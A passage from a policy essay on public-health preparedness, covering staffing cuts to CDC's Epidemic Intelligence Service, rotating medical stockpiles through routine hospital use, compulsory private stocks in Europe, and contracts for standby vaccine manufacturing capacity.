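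The Trump administration twice told many of the corps' officers in 2025 that it would dismiss them. On 14 February, CDC warned the class of 2024 to expect termination emails that afternoon and told the class of 2023 that their status was under review. The Japan Times reported that the two classes had about 140 officers. Around 30 of them were safe for the time being because CDC had hired them through the US Public Health Service, a uniformed service with separate employment rules.

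The dismissals did not go ahead. By 20 February, CDC was saying all the officers were still in their posts (Healio, *CDC disease detectives ‘remain in their positions,’ agency says*, 2025). The agency lost roughly 1,300 other positions in that round of cuts.

A hiring freeze then threatened the next class. In the spring, officers were matching with their future posts, but the health department had not yet approved their hiring. CBS News reported that the department eventually granted an exemption for the class, which was due to start on 30 June.

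On 10 October, during a government shutdown, more than 1,000 CDC employees received layoff notices. They included 70 EIS officers, according to anonymous sources cited by CIDRAP. The health department withdrew about 700 notices the next day, including those sent to the EIS officers, but some 600 people remained dismissed, BioSpace reported in *Chaos at CDC Continues as Hundreds Fired, Rehired*. An unnamed official told Fortune (2025) that a glitch had caused the incorrect notices. The staff union called the episode a "politically-motivated stunt".

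The corps' usefulness may not be what saved it, because the February firings gutted other CDC training programmes whose dismissed staff had helped with outbreaks of flu and dengue, according to *CDC firings undermine public health work far beyond Washington* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Some got their jobs back for legal reasons. *CDC reinstates nearly 200 axed probationary employees* (Washington Examiner, 2025) reported that CDC reinstated 180 probationary employees in March, less than a week after a judge ruled against the order behind the firings.

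The corps had advantages that ordinary public health workers lack. It is famous enough that newspapers call its members "disease detectives", and several former CDC directors began their careers in it. Decades of useful work helped build that reputation, so routine use may have protected the corps indirectly. The officials who reversed the February decision gave no public explanation that would show whether it did.

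### A smaller corps in 2026

The corps avoided mass dismissal but still shrank. CDC's *Epidemic Intelligence Service 2023 Annual Update* reported 172 officers in the classes of 2022 and 2023. As of February 2026, the classes of 2024 and 2025 had 95, a fall of 45 percent, according to CDC's *Epidemic Intelligence Service 2025 Annual Update* (2026). The hiring freeze is a likely cause, though some officers may have left or turned down places because of the uncertainty.

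CDC's workforce as a whole shrank by less, falling 26.7 percent between September 2024 and February 2026, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *The Cost of Cutting American Science*. The periods differ, but once hiring is taken into account, the figures do not suggest that the corps was better protected than the rest of the agency.

The programme continued to operate in 2026, its 75th year. It held its annual conference in April and took applications for the class of 2027 until 19 June. The class of 2024 was due to finish that summer, so the corps' size now depends on how many officers replaced them.

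Staff losses elsewhere in CDC also matter to the corps, because an expert from headquarters supervises every Epi-Aid. A union-backed analysis estimates that CDC's active civil service staff fell from 12,705 in March 2025 to about 8,895 in May 2026, according to CBS News' *CDC staffing drops 30% as layoffs, retirements and resignations reshape agency*. That month, CDC was responding to another Ebola outbreak, which its own analyses suggested could become the worst on record. One of its centres asked staff to volunteer for the response, including for passenger screening at US airports. Half of the 340 respondents to a survey at that centre described their morale as low, according to Federal News Network's *CDC's Ebola fight contends with staffing cuts and low employee morale* (2026).

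These cuts show that the political argument for routine use is incomplete, because the executive can leave a service without staff even when its users have persuaded the legislature to keep funding it. The union counts about 50 CDC programmes that have full funding from Congress but few people to run them, according to ABC News' *CDC lags in hiring behind other health agencies after DOGE cuts* (2026). CDC hired only 95 people between January and July 2026. In October, its leaders told staff that a hiring plan was almost ready, but employees had heard similar messages since March, as Heckman (2026) reported in *CDC hiring plan and more permanent leadership coming soon, director tells staff*.

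## Rotating emergency stocks through everyday use

Medical supplies age even in a well-run warehouse. A government with a static reserve buys goods, stores them and destroys them when they expire. It can instead rotate the reserve by issuing goods to ordinary users while there is still time to use them, then replacing them. This keeps the warehouse equally full and lets hospitals use goods that would otherwise be wasted.

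### Expired masks in the United States and Canada

When covid arrived, the US Strategic National Stockpile held 12.6 million N95 respirators. A 2022 GAO audit found that most of the stockpile's protective equipment dated from the 2009 flu pandemic, and that from 2015 to 2019 the health department made no commitment of more than $1 million to buy more. The National Academies report that when states asked for help in March 2020, officials judged the leftovers from 2009 to be past their shelf life and unusable. But CDC soon let hospitals use some expired models, because tests on stockpiled samples showed that most still filtered properly.

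Canadian officials discarded an estimated two million N95 masks when they closed a federal warehouse in Regina in September 2019, according to the Canadian Taxpayers Federation's *Federal government trashed millions worth of PPE before COVID struck* (2021), which draws on government records. The masks had expired years earlier. During the pandemic, the provinces asked the federal stockpile for 3.26 million N95 masks and received 130,380, or 4 percent, according to figures that a member of parliament read to a committee, transcribed on openparliament.ca. If the government had regularly replaced the two million masks before they expired, they would have covered about 60 percent of the request.

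*Securing Personal Protective Equipment and Medical Devices* (Auditor General of Canada, 2021) found that the federal agency in charge had no rationale for how much it stored and did not track the age or expiry date of some items. The agency's internal auditors had reported problems with obsolete stock in 2010. Managers need a reliable list of expiry dates before they can rotate stock.

Goods can expire in huge numbers even when hospitals use them every day, as happened in Ontario after 2020. From 2021 onwards, the province wrote off more than a billion items of protective equipment that had cost 1.4 billion Canadian dollars, CJME reported. Ontario's auditor general found that the province had kept buying at pandemic levels while demand fell, and that some products went unused because of poor quality.

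### The limit on rotation

Suppose a reserve holds *S* items and ordinary users take *D* items a year from it, always the oldest first. A new item then waits *S*/*D* years for its turn. If its shelf life is *L* years, it reaches the user with *L* − *S*/*D* years left. Hospitals need time to use what they receive, so suppose they insist on at least *m* years. They will accept the item only if *L* − *S*/*D* is at least *m*, which gives:

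*S* ≤ *D* × (*L* − *m*)

Nothing in the reserve has to expire if ordinary use can turn over all of it while the items still have enough shelf life left for users. If gloves last five years and hospitals want one year left when they receive them, for example, the reserve can hold up to four years of ordinary use.

The formula can also be rearranged to give the routine use a reserve needs, which is *S*/(*L* − *m*). The table assumes that every product has a five-year shelf life, with one year left at delivery. The glove and respirator figures are the federal government's targets for a 90-day supply, as GAO reports them. The vaccine figure is one dose for everyone in the country, and the antitoxin figure is invented because the real one is secret.

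| Product | Reserve | Routine use needed to avoid waste | Is there that much use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gloves | 4.5 billion | 1.1 billion a year | Yes: it comes to about 500 a day for each of some 6,000 US hospitals |
| N95 respirators | 300 million | 75 million a year | Uncertain: about 34 a day per hospital, which a small hospital may not need in a quiet year |
| Smallpox vaccine | 330 million doses | 82 million doses a year | No: almost nobody needs it routinely |
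| Anthrax antitoxin | 50,000 courses | 12,500 patients a year | No: the country usually has a handful of anthrax cases a year, or none |

A reserve above the limit can still rotate in part. The best a manager can do is issue *D* items a year just before they become too old for hospitals, and keep the rest until they expire. The number wasted each year is then:

waste = (*S* − *D* × (*L* − *m*)) / *L*

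If American hospitals ordinarily used 25 million N95s a year, rotation could keep a stock of 100 million from expiring. In a reserve of 300 million, 40 million would still expire each year, compared with 60 million without rotation. Governments can also exceed their stockpile targets. By February 2022, the US stockpile held 626 million N95s, and even with rotation at the same rate of use, about 105 million would have expired each year. The White House had begun giving away 400 million the month before, which reduced the excess but did not create regular users.

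The derivation assumes that purchases are spread evenly over time, but governments tend to buy a whole reserve at once during a scare, so everything expires at about the same time. The limit is still *D* × (*L* − *m*) if hospitals start drawing on the new stock immediately. Each year of delay lowers the limit by one year's use, and after *L* − *m* years hospitals will no longer take any of the stock. Hospitals would have had to start using the American masks from 2009 almost as soon as the flu pandemic ended.

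Even for a common product, a reserve can be too large to rotate through everyday use. The health department found that it needed more of some oral antibiotics than suppliers could count on selling before the drugs expired, according to *The Strategic National Stockpile*, a Congressional Research Service report (Kuiken and Gottron, 2023). Doctors prescribe these drugs every day, but the stockpile needs enough to treat whole cities after an anthrax attack.

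### Products with almost no routine use

Smallpox vaccine and anthrax antitoxin have to stay in a static reserve. Rotation can prevent the waste of at most *D* × (1 − *m*/*L*) items a year, however large the reserve is. If two patients a year needed the antitoxin, rotation would save at most 1.6 courses a year, while a static reserve of 50,000 courses would lose 10,000 a year to expiry. No contract with hospitals could change this, because hospitals have no patients who need the drug.

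This covers a large part of the American stockpile. Products for anthrax and smallpox made up about three quarters of its spending on medical products between 2015 and 2021, excluding covid supplies. Some of that money went to antibiotics, which do have ordinary users. In December 2019, the health department expected products for these two threats to cost $1.04 billion in 2022, more than the $845 million Congress gave the entire stockpile that year. A separate fund, Project BioShield, pays for some of these products.

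A second use can create some routine demand for an emergency product. Jynneos, a newer smallpox vaccine, also protects against mpox, and since the 2022 outbreak clinics have given it to people at risk. Clinics could rotate a small reserve of Jynneos this way, but they use far too few doses to rotate one meant for the whole population.

For everything else, the main way to cut waste is to test whether old stock still works. The US Defense Department and the FDA set up the Shelf Life Extension Program in 1986. A federal stockpile sends samples from a production lot nearing expiry, the FDA tests their stability, and the whole lot gets a later date if they pass. ASPR's *Inventory Overview*, from the health department office that runs the stockpile, says the first round of testing typically adds 12 to 24 months. Two extra years on a five-year drug would cut the share the government must replace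 each year from 20 percent to 14 percent. The gain can be much larger. In 2020, the FDA's *Expiration Dating Extension* set a 15-year limit for certain stockpiled lots of Tamiflu, a flu drug.

Testing does little for a rotating reserve, because the extension applies only while the goods remain under federal control in approved storage. The stockpile also stopped printing new dates on extended products in 2012, because relabelling was expensive and made the goods unavailable during the work. A hospital would therefore receive a box that looks expired. A manager has to decide well before the original expiry date whether to issue a lot or keep it for testing. As of September 2023, only federal stockpiles could join the programme, so state stockpiles could not keep lots for testing.

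### Paying suppliers to rotate the stock

Under vendor-managed inventory, a government pays a supplier to hold an agreed quantity of a product beyond what the supplier needs for its normal business. The supplier sells the oldest goods in this reserve to its ordinary customers and replaces them with new ones, so the government doesn't have to replace expired goods. Under a related arrangement called consignment, the supplier also owns the reserve, and the government buys items only when it uses them.

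Kuiken and Gottron report that goods held by vendors take 24 to 36 hours to arrive, compared with 12 hours for the stockpile's own ready-packed containers. Vendor deliveries are fast enough for most epidemics but not for a nerve gas attack, so the government keeps antidotes in local hospitals and fire stations.

The US government ended all its vendor contracts in 2017. Officials told GAO that the contracts were not cost-effective or did not improve preparedness, for example because the vendors' distribution sites were too close together. Rotation did not protect this part of the stockpile from cuts. Hospitals that buy gloves from a distributor may not know that the boxes passed through a federal reserve, so they may have no reason to defend it.

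The contracts came back into use during covid and totaled almost $1.1 billion in 2020 and 2021, but very little of that was for rotation. About 60 percent paid for packing and distributing vaccination kits. Only one contract, worth $2 million, required the vendor to rotate a product, an expensive drug with a short shelf life. Officials told GAO that rotation made sense for that drug, but that it generally costs more than it saves for protective equipment, which is cheaper and lasts longer.

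For example, if a $5 box of gloves lasted five years, it would lose $1 of its value a year, so rotation would be worthwhile only if it added less than $1 a year to the cost of storing each box. A $500 vial that lasted two years would lose $250 a year, which would pay for much more handling. So although gloves are easy to rotate, there is little financial reason to do so. The case for rotating them is stronger if the government would otherwise neglect to replace them, as it did after 2009.

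Research on rotation contracts supports rotating emergency stock selectively. Zhou and Olsen (2017), in *Inventory rotation of medical supplies for emergency response*, modelled a national reserve that passes a long-lasting product, such as latex gloves, to a hospital. In their model, the cheapest policy is to start rotating stock only after it reaches a critical age, which avoids the cost of moving boxes that are still years from expiry. Zhou and Olsen (2018), in *Rotating the medical supplies for emergency response*, later ran a simulation that added emergencies, delivery delays and several hospitals. Rotation could still save a lot of money, but letting some stock expire was sometimes cheaper than saving all of it. Both results come from models and depend on hospitals ordering as the models assume.

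### US law since 2022

A government could also rotate its own stock by selling it to hospitals. A 2021 White House strategy called for this, but the U.S. stockpile had no legal authority to sell anything. Congress granted a narrower power in December 2022. Under the U.S. Code, the health secretary may sell stock only if it exceeds what the stockpile needs and is not worth the cost of keeping. The secretary may sell only to federal agencies and state, local or Tribal governments. The stockpile can spend the proceeds on new supplies, but the power to sell ends on 30 September 2028.

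This lets officials clear a surplus, such as the N95s above the 300 million target. It does not let them rotate stock by selling a private hospital masks that are still needed in the stockpile and buying fresh ones. For that, they have to use vendors. The same law expressly allows vendor-managed contracts and requires annual reports to Congress on them. GAO must also assess a selection of them in its reviews from 2027. The law also allows contracts for reserved factory capacity.

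Another approach is to store drugs' active ingredients, which tend to be cheaper and to keep longer than finished medicines, although a factory must still turn them into pills or injections. In August 2025, President Trump ordered officials to build up a six-month reserve of the active ingredients for about two dozen critical drugs. ASPR had started a similar effort during covid, covering 25 ingredients, but cancelled it by March 2022.

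### Compulsory stocks in Europe

Finland and Switzerland require private firms to hold much of the reserve. A Finnish law of 2008 requires drug manufacturers, importers and hospitals to keep between three and ten months' normal consumption of important medicines. The state compensates firms for part of the cost from a fund financed by a levy on energy. In Switzerland, firms that import or sell essential goods, including fuel, grain and antibiotics, hold enough to cover roughly three to four and a half months of normal demand. They own the goods and can finance them with cheap, federally guaranteed loans. A surcharge on the goods pays for storage.

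Firms rotate these stocks through their ordinary business, and governments set the requirement in a way that keeps it below the limit. If a firm must hold *k* years of normal use, *S* equals *k* × *D*, so the condition for avoiding waste becomes *k* ≤ *L* − *m*, which does not depend on sales volume. A medicine with a three-year shelf life that hospitals want to receive with one year remaining can support a compulsory stock of up to two years' normal use. Even Finland's ten-month requirement is less than half of that.

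The weakness of this method is that it ties the reserve to normal demand. It works well when a foreign factory closes or a border shuts, because people still need the usual amount. But if an epidemic makes hospitals use masks ten times as fast, a three-month stock lasts nine days. The method also provides no supplies for a disease that nobody normally treats. Finland therefore also keeps state-owned reserves, from which it released masks in March 2020.

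Other European countries have moved towards compulsory stocks since covid. A 2023 German law requires manufacturers to hold six months' supply of many off-patent medicines that they sell to health insurers at a discount. One country's new stock can cause shortages in another, because manufacturers have to fill it from the same limited production. The European Commission's draft Critical Medicines Act of March 2025 included a safeguard against national stock requirements that harm other member states. The Commission's stockpiling strategy, published that July, proposed a network for governments to coordinate their stocks. The EU also has a shared emergency reserve, rescEU, which member countries store on its behalf.

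### Contract terms that protect the reserve

Rotation gives suppliers and hospitals a say in whether the reserve exists, and neither has much reason to think about it between emergencies.

Hospitals may switch to a cheaper brand, which lowers *D* however large the national market is, because *D* counts only the goods that users take from the reserve. Suppose a reserve holds 40 million respirators and hospitals take 10 million a year. With the same shelf-life figures as before, the reserve is exactly at its limit. If half of the orders go to a competitor, the limit falls to 20 million, and 4 million respirators a year will expire. The contract should commit hospitals to a minimum quantity each year, at a price that follows the market. It should also let the supplier change brands if the new product meets the same standard, and have nurses try the product before the government orders millions.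 Such a trial might have shown Ontario earlier that staff would not use some of its equipment.

A supplier may also count its normal working stock as the reserve. If a distributor usually has 30 days of stock and the government pays it to hold 60 days more, the warehouse should never contain less than 90. A distributor that counts its working stock could hold only 60, and the government would have bought only 30 extra days. To prevent this, the contract should set the normal level from sales records that predate the deal and require a minimum of that level plus the reserve. The National Academies warn that a supplier can promise the same unit to several customers without any of them knowing. The supplier should therefore disclose every other reserve it has promised, and auditors should compare the total with the stock on its shelves.

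The third danger is that a rush of orders empties the reserve at the start of an emergency. Hospitals hear of a new disease and order extra, while the supplier's own deliveries stop. If orders rise fourfold, a 60-day reserve runs out in 15 days, possibly before anyone has declared an emergency, and the stock goes to whoever ordered first. The contract should cap each customer's orders at, say, 20 percent above its recent average whenever total orders jump, and forbid the supplier to go below the minimum without the government's written permission. In Finland, for example, firms need permission from the medicines agency to let their compulsory stocks of medicines fall below the required level.

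The penalty for breaking these terms has to reflect emergency prices. If a supplier loses only its annual fee, it may earn far more than that fee by selling the masks to the highest bidder when prices have risen tenfold. The government can avoid this by owning the goods and paying the supplier only to store and rotate them, or by setting the penalty at the cost of buying replacements at the time.

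## Paying for spare vaccine factories, and why many were sold or left idle

A government can rotate stocks of gloves and masks, but it can't stockpile a vaccine against a virus nobody has seen before. It needs a factory that can start making the vaccine quickly. Part of that factory has to be empty or easy to convert when the emergency comes, but the owner earns money by keeping it full.

Vaccine sales alone do not give companies enough reason to keep spare capacity. A company that gets the same price in September as in March has little reason to pay for faster production. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023), in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, note that covid vaccines sold for $6 to $40. They cite an estimate that in early 2021, the capacity to make one more course of vaccine a year was worth $5,800 to society.

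Building ahead of time is also expensive. *What We Know (and Don’t Know) About Global Vaccine Manufacturing Capacity* (Shafira and McDonnell, 2025) puts the cost of a vaccine plant at between $50 million and more than $700 million, and reports that Pfizer took five years to build one in the United States. At a workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Global Health Risk Framework* (2016), one participant said that large companies could afford to keep such capacity idle but small and medium-sized ones would find it very difficult.

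### When standby is worth the money

A government can compare the yearly cost of standby with the losses it can expect standby to prevent. Standby is worth paying for if:

yearly cost < yearly chance of an emergency × months saved × loss avoided per month

Suppose a country puts the chance of a severe pandemic at 2 percent a year and expects a reserved factory to bring vaccination forward by three months, avoiding $10 billion of losses a month. Keeping the factory on standby is then worth up to 0.02 × 3 × $10 billion, or $600 million a year. These numbers are invented, but any such estimate depends heavily on whether the factory works and whether a shortage of manufacturing capacity is what would delay vaccination.

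| Assumption | Most that standby is worth per year |
|---|---|
| The factory works and saves three months | $600 million |
| The factory has only an even chance of working | $300 million |
| Clinical trials hold up the vaccine, so the factory saves only one month | $200 million |
| Both problems apply | $100 million |

The owner has a minimum price too. Take the vial-filling plant described earlier, which fills 70,000 vials a week and keeps room for 30,000 more. If the owner could sell those 30,000 at a profit of $2 each, keeping the room free means giving up about $3.1 million a year, and the owner will want at least that much to do it. If demand falls and nobody would have bought those vials, spare capacity is easier to find, because the owner gives up nothing by leaving it idle. But it is also harder to keep, because the plant still needs staff and maintenance and has fewer sales to pay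 for them.

### An estimate for the whole world

Glennerster and colleagues applied similar reasoning to the whole world. They used epidemics since 1600 to estimate how severe pandemics tend to be, and the last 20 years of data to estimate how often they occur. By their estimate, the chance of a pandemic at least as severe as covid is about 1 percent a year, and pandemics cost the world an average of $712 billion a year, counting years without one. Deaths account for 73 percent of this, lost economic output for 16 percent and lost schooling for 11 percent.

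They then modelled a programme that would spend $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year on upkeep. It would add enough capacity to make 24 billion courses of vaccine a year, several times what the world would need, because nobody knows in advance which vaccines will succeed. In the model, only 30 percent of the capacity is set up for a successful vaccine when regulators approve it. Another 40 percent can switch to one after two months for mRNA vaccines or six months for other types, and the rest is useless in that pandemic.

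The programme would vaccinate 70 percent of the world about seven months earlier than if governments waited for a pandemic before investing. The table shows its value up to the end of the next serious pandemic, meaning one at least half as severe as covid.

| Present value, in billions of dollars | With advance investment | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost, after rental income | 50 | 15 | 35 |
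| Losses avoided | 785 | 246 | 539 |
| Net benefit | 735 | 231 | 504 |

The low cost depends on the assumption that the programme can recover 70 percent of its spending on capacity by renting the factories to drug companies between pandemics. This is doubtful because the programme would add room for 24 billion courses beyond what ordinary vaccination needs, and the world used only about 6 billion doses of all vaccines in 2019. Drug companies could not fill that much extra capacity.

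The programme would still be worthwhile without rental income. Setting that income to zero in the paper's cost formula raises the extra cost from $35 billion to about $137 billion, leaving a net gain of about $400 billion. Spread over the years until the next serious pandemic, the losses avoided are worth roughly $30 billion a year, while the programme costs about $2 billion a year with rental income and $8 billion without it.

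The result also holds when other assumptions change. Halving the assumed chance of a pandemic reduces the gain to $293 billion, and the chance would have to be 20 times lower for the programme to lose money. It is less certain that so much new capacity would work when needed, because the model does not directly account for a factory spoiling its own vaccine.

Countries may also wait for each other to pay, because a country that builds early competes less for scarce supplies during a pandemic, which helps those that did not build. But Glennerster and colleagues estimate that the United States would gain $61 billion, and Brazil $15 billion, by investing alone, so neither would need to wait for an international agreement.

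### Factories that governments sold or nobody ordered from

Governments have often given up vaccine factories instead of paying to keep them. The Dutch state made vaccines for its national programme at Bilthoven for decades. In 2009, ministers decided to give up production, arguing that the plant needed costly investment and that the country could buy vaccines on the market. In 2012, the state sold the business, by then called Bilthoven Biologicals, to the Serum Institute of India for tens of millions of euros.

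The Serum Institute kept the factory running after the sale because it wanted the factory's expertise in injectable polio vaccine, which children need every year. But the Dutch government lost the power to decide what the factory made. Public money has since bought back some of that power, because the European Union now pays companies including Bilthoven Biologicals to reserve capacity, according to the trade magazine The Medicine Maker.

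Britain sold the Vaccines Manufacturing and Innovation Centre at Harwell, near Oxford, before the factory had made anything. The government announced £66 million for the centre in 2018. It was meant to help universities and small companies develop vaccines, and to make enough for the whole population within about six months in an emergency. During covid, the government added money to finish it sooner, bringing the public commitment to around £200 million.

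The non-profit company in charge sold the unfinished centre to Catalent, an American contract manufacturer, in April 2022. Ministers argued that the country had gained other vaccine capacity since 2018. Catalent planned to spend up to £120 million to complete the site but later halted the work. Researchers wanted to use the centre, but it had no large routine customer whose orders would have covered its costs.

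In South Africa, Aspen Pharmacare had been filling vials of Johnson & Johnson's covid vaccine under contract, and in March 2022 it gained the right to sell the vaccine in Africa under its own brand. Months later it still had no orders. African countries had received large donations of vaccine, and demand was falling. That August, Aspen agreed to make four of the Serum Institute's routine vaccines for African markets instead. In 2024, the vaccine alliance Gavi launched a fund of up to $1.2 billion over ten years to subsidise African manufacturers, with part of the money tied to the doses they sell.

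Much of the new mRNA capacity was also at risk. At their peak, manufacturers made 580 million doses of mRNA covid vaccine a month. Even at that rate, they would have needed more than a year and a half to make two doses for 70 percent of the world. Still, Glennerster and colleagues report that companies were closing some of this capacity as demand for the vaccine fell.

### Four ways to pay

Governments have tried to keep capacity available by relying on commercial work, paying reservation fees, promising long-term purchases and passing laws that require support for it.

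| Arrangement | What the government pays for | What it should get | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| US centres, 2012 | Setting up three sites, then individual orders | At least 50 million finished doses of flu vaccine from each site | Within four months of a flu pandemic |
| EU FAB, 2023 | Yearly fees to reserve capacity | Up to 325 million doses a year | On activation, but the headline target is a yearly rate, not a deadline |
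| Moderna's British agreement, 2022 | Ten years of vaccine purchases | Up to 250 million doses a year in a pandemic | Priority access to the plant's output |
| US "warm-base" law, 2022 | Contracts and grants, as the health department awards them | Whatever each award specifies | "Rapidly", with no number of days |

### The US centres and the Baltimore contamination

The US health department set up its Centers for Innovation in Advanced Development and Manufacturing after vaccine arrived too late in the 2009 flu pandemic. It chose Emergent BioSolutions in Baltimore, Texas A&M University, and a Novartis plant in North Carolina that now belongs to the flu vaccine maker Seqirus. According to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), the sites could do commercial work between pandemics as long as they handed over their flu vaccine capacity on request. They were also supposed to train workers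 and help other companies develop emergency drugs and vaccines.

The sites did too little of this work. Before covid, the department used the programme's money to increase their manufacturing capacity and spent relatively little on emergency products. The only production it funded was of small batches of drug ingredients for other manufacturers. An internal review found that the lack of regular manufacturing had prevented the sites from learning to produce quickly at large scale. Officials blamed a shortage of dedicated funding and difficulty attracting outside manufacturers. In GAO's terms, the programme had built capacity, meaning buildings and equipment, without enough capability, which includes skilled workers and quality control.

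Covid was the first full test. In May 2020, the department gave Emergent an order worth $628 million to reserve and expand its capacity, and added $30 million that July, according to contract records published by ProPublica. GovConWire, a news site for government contractors, reported that $542.8 million of the first order was for manufacturing services and $85.5 million for expansion. Texas A&M received $264.7 million, also to reserve and expand capacity.

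Emergent's Baltimore plant made ingredients for both the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines. In early 2021, material from the AstraZeneca vaccine contaminated a Johnson & Johnson batch large enough for about 15 million doses. The FDA halted production that April, and the government ended its agreement with Emergent in November.

Maryland Matters' *Congressional Report* describes an investigation that found Emergent destroyed the equivalent of about 400 million doses between late 2020 and mid-2021, including 330 million because of poor quality control. Employees knew of problems and removed tags marking suspect batches before FDA officials visited in February 2021.

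More routine work would probably have helped Emergent find and train staff, but it might not have stopped people from hiding defects. Making two vaccines in one plant also created a risk that making only one would not have. *Strategies to Boost Vaccines Manufacturing Capability* (Jomary, 2026), an engineering article, recommends that such plants physically separate production areas and control how people and materials move between them. The government therefore needed to check how Emergent handled two products at once, as well as how much it could make.

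The centres had so little routine use that they are weak evidence against it in general. The government allowed the sites to seek commercial customers, but permission did not create demand. The North Carolina plant, by contrast, made flu vaccine every year, and Seqirus still supplies the government with H5N1 vaccine. But the plant has not had to make the promised 50 million doses in four months, so its ability to do so remains untested.

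The department has since replaced the programme with a partnership called BioMaP, which uses more flexible contracts to attract companies. GAO warned in 2023 that the new programme had no sustainable source of funding. Officials said in 2022 that they had only half the contracting staff they needed for their existing work.

### Reservation fees in the European Union

In June 2023, the European Commission signed contracts with manufacturers in several countries to reserve capacity for emergencies. The network, EU FAB, covers mRNA, protein and viral-vector vaccines, which use a harmless virus to carry genetic instructions. The Medicine Maker lists Bilthoven Biologicals, three Spanish companies, and Pfizer subsidiaries in Ireland and Belgium. The Commission set a budget of up to €160 million a year, or about €0.49 per dose of annual capacity.

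That is cheap if the capacity works. If a pandemic as severe as covid has a 1 percent chance of occurring each year, the capacity would need to prevent €16 billion of losses in that pandemic to justify the fee. However, the capacity is modest. At 325 million doses a year, the network would need almost two years to make two doses for 70 percent of the EU's 450 million people. It would mainly be useful as an addition to what other European factories could produce.

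The fees have a clear advantage over the American arrangement when vaccine sales fall, because manufacturers earn them by staying ready. But the fees also give manufacturers a reason to promise capacity they would struggle to use, and no pandemic has yet tested the network. Thomas Zimmer of ISPE, a pharmaceutical engineering society, told The Medicine Maker that nobody can predict whether the reserved capacity will suit the next vaccine. He added that manufacturers could run more shifts, but would need a long time to train people for sterile filling.

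### Moderna's long-term agreements

Britain, Canada and Australia each have an agreement with Moderna that runs for about ten years. Under these agreements, the company built mRNA vaccine factories at Harwell, in Laval near Montreal, and in Melbourne. All three had opened by the end of 2025. The governments buy vaccines for their routine programmes and expect priority in a pandemic, but they have kept the prices secret.

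The Harwell plant is designed to make up to 100 million doses a year in normal times and 250 million in a pandemic. The Canadian and Australian plants are each designed to make about 100 million doses a year. At full pandemic output, Harwell could make two doses for everyone in Britain in just under seven months.

The plants' everyday work closely matches what they would do in an emergency, because switching from one mRNA vaccine to another means changing the genetic sequence while keeping most of the equipment and production steps. Regular covid vaccine production keeps staff practised and lets inspectors check the plants' production. But none of the three plants has had to switch to a vaccine for a new pandemic, and one company's technology may not suit the next virus.

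Demand is the weak point. In autumn 2025, England offered covid vaccine only to people aged 75 and over, older care home residents and people with weakened immune systems. Britain has about six million people over 75. Even if all of them had two doses a year, they would use only about an eighth of Harwell's normal capacity. Moderna would have to fill the rest with exports or other mRNA vaccines, such as one for flu. Moderna's worldwide product sales fell from about $18 billion in 2022 to $3 billion in 2024.

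The agreements protect the factories from this decline for a while, because the governments have promised to keep buying. Political support will be tested in the early 2030s, when the governments have to decide whether to renew the agreements.

### What the warm-base law requires

In December 2022, Congress passed a provision titled "Warm-base manufacturing capacity for medical countermeasures". Sekar (2023), in a report for Congress titled *PREVENT Pandemics Act (P.L. 117-328, Division FF, Title II)*, defines warm-base manufacturing as a facility's capacity to produce emergency medical products rapidly. A factory can meet that definition without making anything between emergencies.

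The provision changed the law governing the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the health department office that had run the 2012 centres. The U.S. Code's *Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority* requires the health secretary to make awards to "support, maintain, and improve domestic manufacturing surge capacity and capabilities". BARDA must regularly discuss with the companies how they plan to use the capacity and whether they can maintain it, and the companies must report on their readiness every year.

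These duties are useful, especially after the experience in Baltimore, but the provision doesn't specify a number of doses or a delivery deadline, or require a trial production run. The department could comply by funding either a busy factory or a nearly idle one. Reading a company's annual report is a much weaker check than asking the company to make a batch.

*Bridging the Gap* (2026), from the manufacturer Emergent BioSolutions, describes the law more broadly than it is written, claiming that Congress directed BARDA and the FDA to establish warm-base capacity. Under the statute, the health secretary and BARDA are responsible for supporting capacity, and they consult the FDA on whether the factories meet manufacturing standards. Emergent sells emergency vaccines and drugs to governments, so it has an interest in a broad reading.

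### The mRNA cancellations of 2025

The health department still had considerable discretion, and it soon used it to cut support for mRNA vaccines. In May 2025, it cancelled an award of about $590 million to Moderna for mRNA vaccines against flu strains that might cause a pandemic, including H5N1. The cancellation also ended the government's option to buy the vaccine. In August, the department announced it was winding down 22 BARDA projects on mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million.

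Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. argued that mRNA vaccines do not protect effectively against upper-airway infections such as covid and flu. Many vaccine researchers objected that the covid vaccines had greatly reduced severe illness and death, and that few other technologies can produce a new vaccine as quickly.

The cancellations mainly affected vaccine development, not the factories in Britain, Canada and Australia or the European reservation fees. But a factory can start production much sooner if researchers have already tested a suitable vaccine and settled the dose. CEPI, an international fund for epidemic vaccines, later restored some of that preparation by agreeing to help pay for a late-stage trial of Moderna's H5N1 vaccine, but the United States still lost its option to buy the vaccine.

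The warm-base law did not prevent any of this. It directs the department to support advanced manufacturing and "platform technologies", which can produce many different vaccines with similar methods, but it does not name mRNA. A purchase agreement with a cancellation penalty would have protected a manufacturer more than the department's general duty to support capacity.

### What the money has to keep ready

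A reserved building saves no time if the owner still has to hire workers and order vials. Emergent's white paper gives estimates, based on the company's own experience, of how long it takes to expand production of emergency drugs and vaccines:

- Hiring enough people to triple the workforce takes 8 to 12 months, and fully qualifying them can take up to two years.
- Vials, stoppers and filters often take 12 to 18 months to arrive.
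- Companies typically book sterile filling slots 12 months ahead.
- New filling lines or high-security production rooms take at least a year.

Emergent benefits if governments believe these figures, and companies moved faster during covid with enormous public support. The figures are still a good reason for any standby payment to cover staff, supplies and filling slots. In the earlier example, a factory was worth up to $600 million a year because it saved three months, so it would lose all of that value if it had to wait three months longer than its competitors for vials.

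Equipment that is easy to convert can help. Jomary recommends replacing fixed steel tanks, which must be cleaned and revalidated between products, with disposable plastic bags and tubing. She cites a study in which this reduced the space a plant needed by 38 percent and its workforce by 21 percent. But Shafira and McDonnell list disposable bioreactor bags among the supplies that can hold up production, so a plant that relies on them needs its own reserve. The Center for Global Development notes that flexible equipment often costs more, and manufacturers have little reason to buy it unless someone helps to pay.

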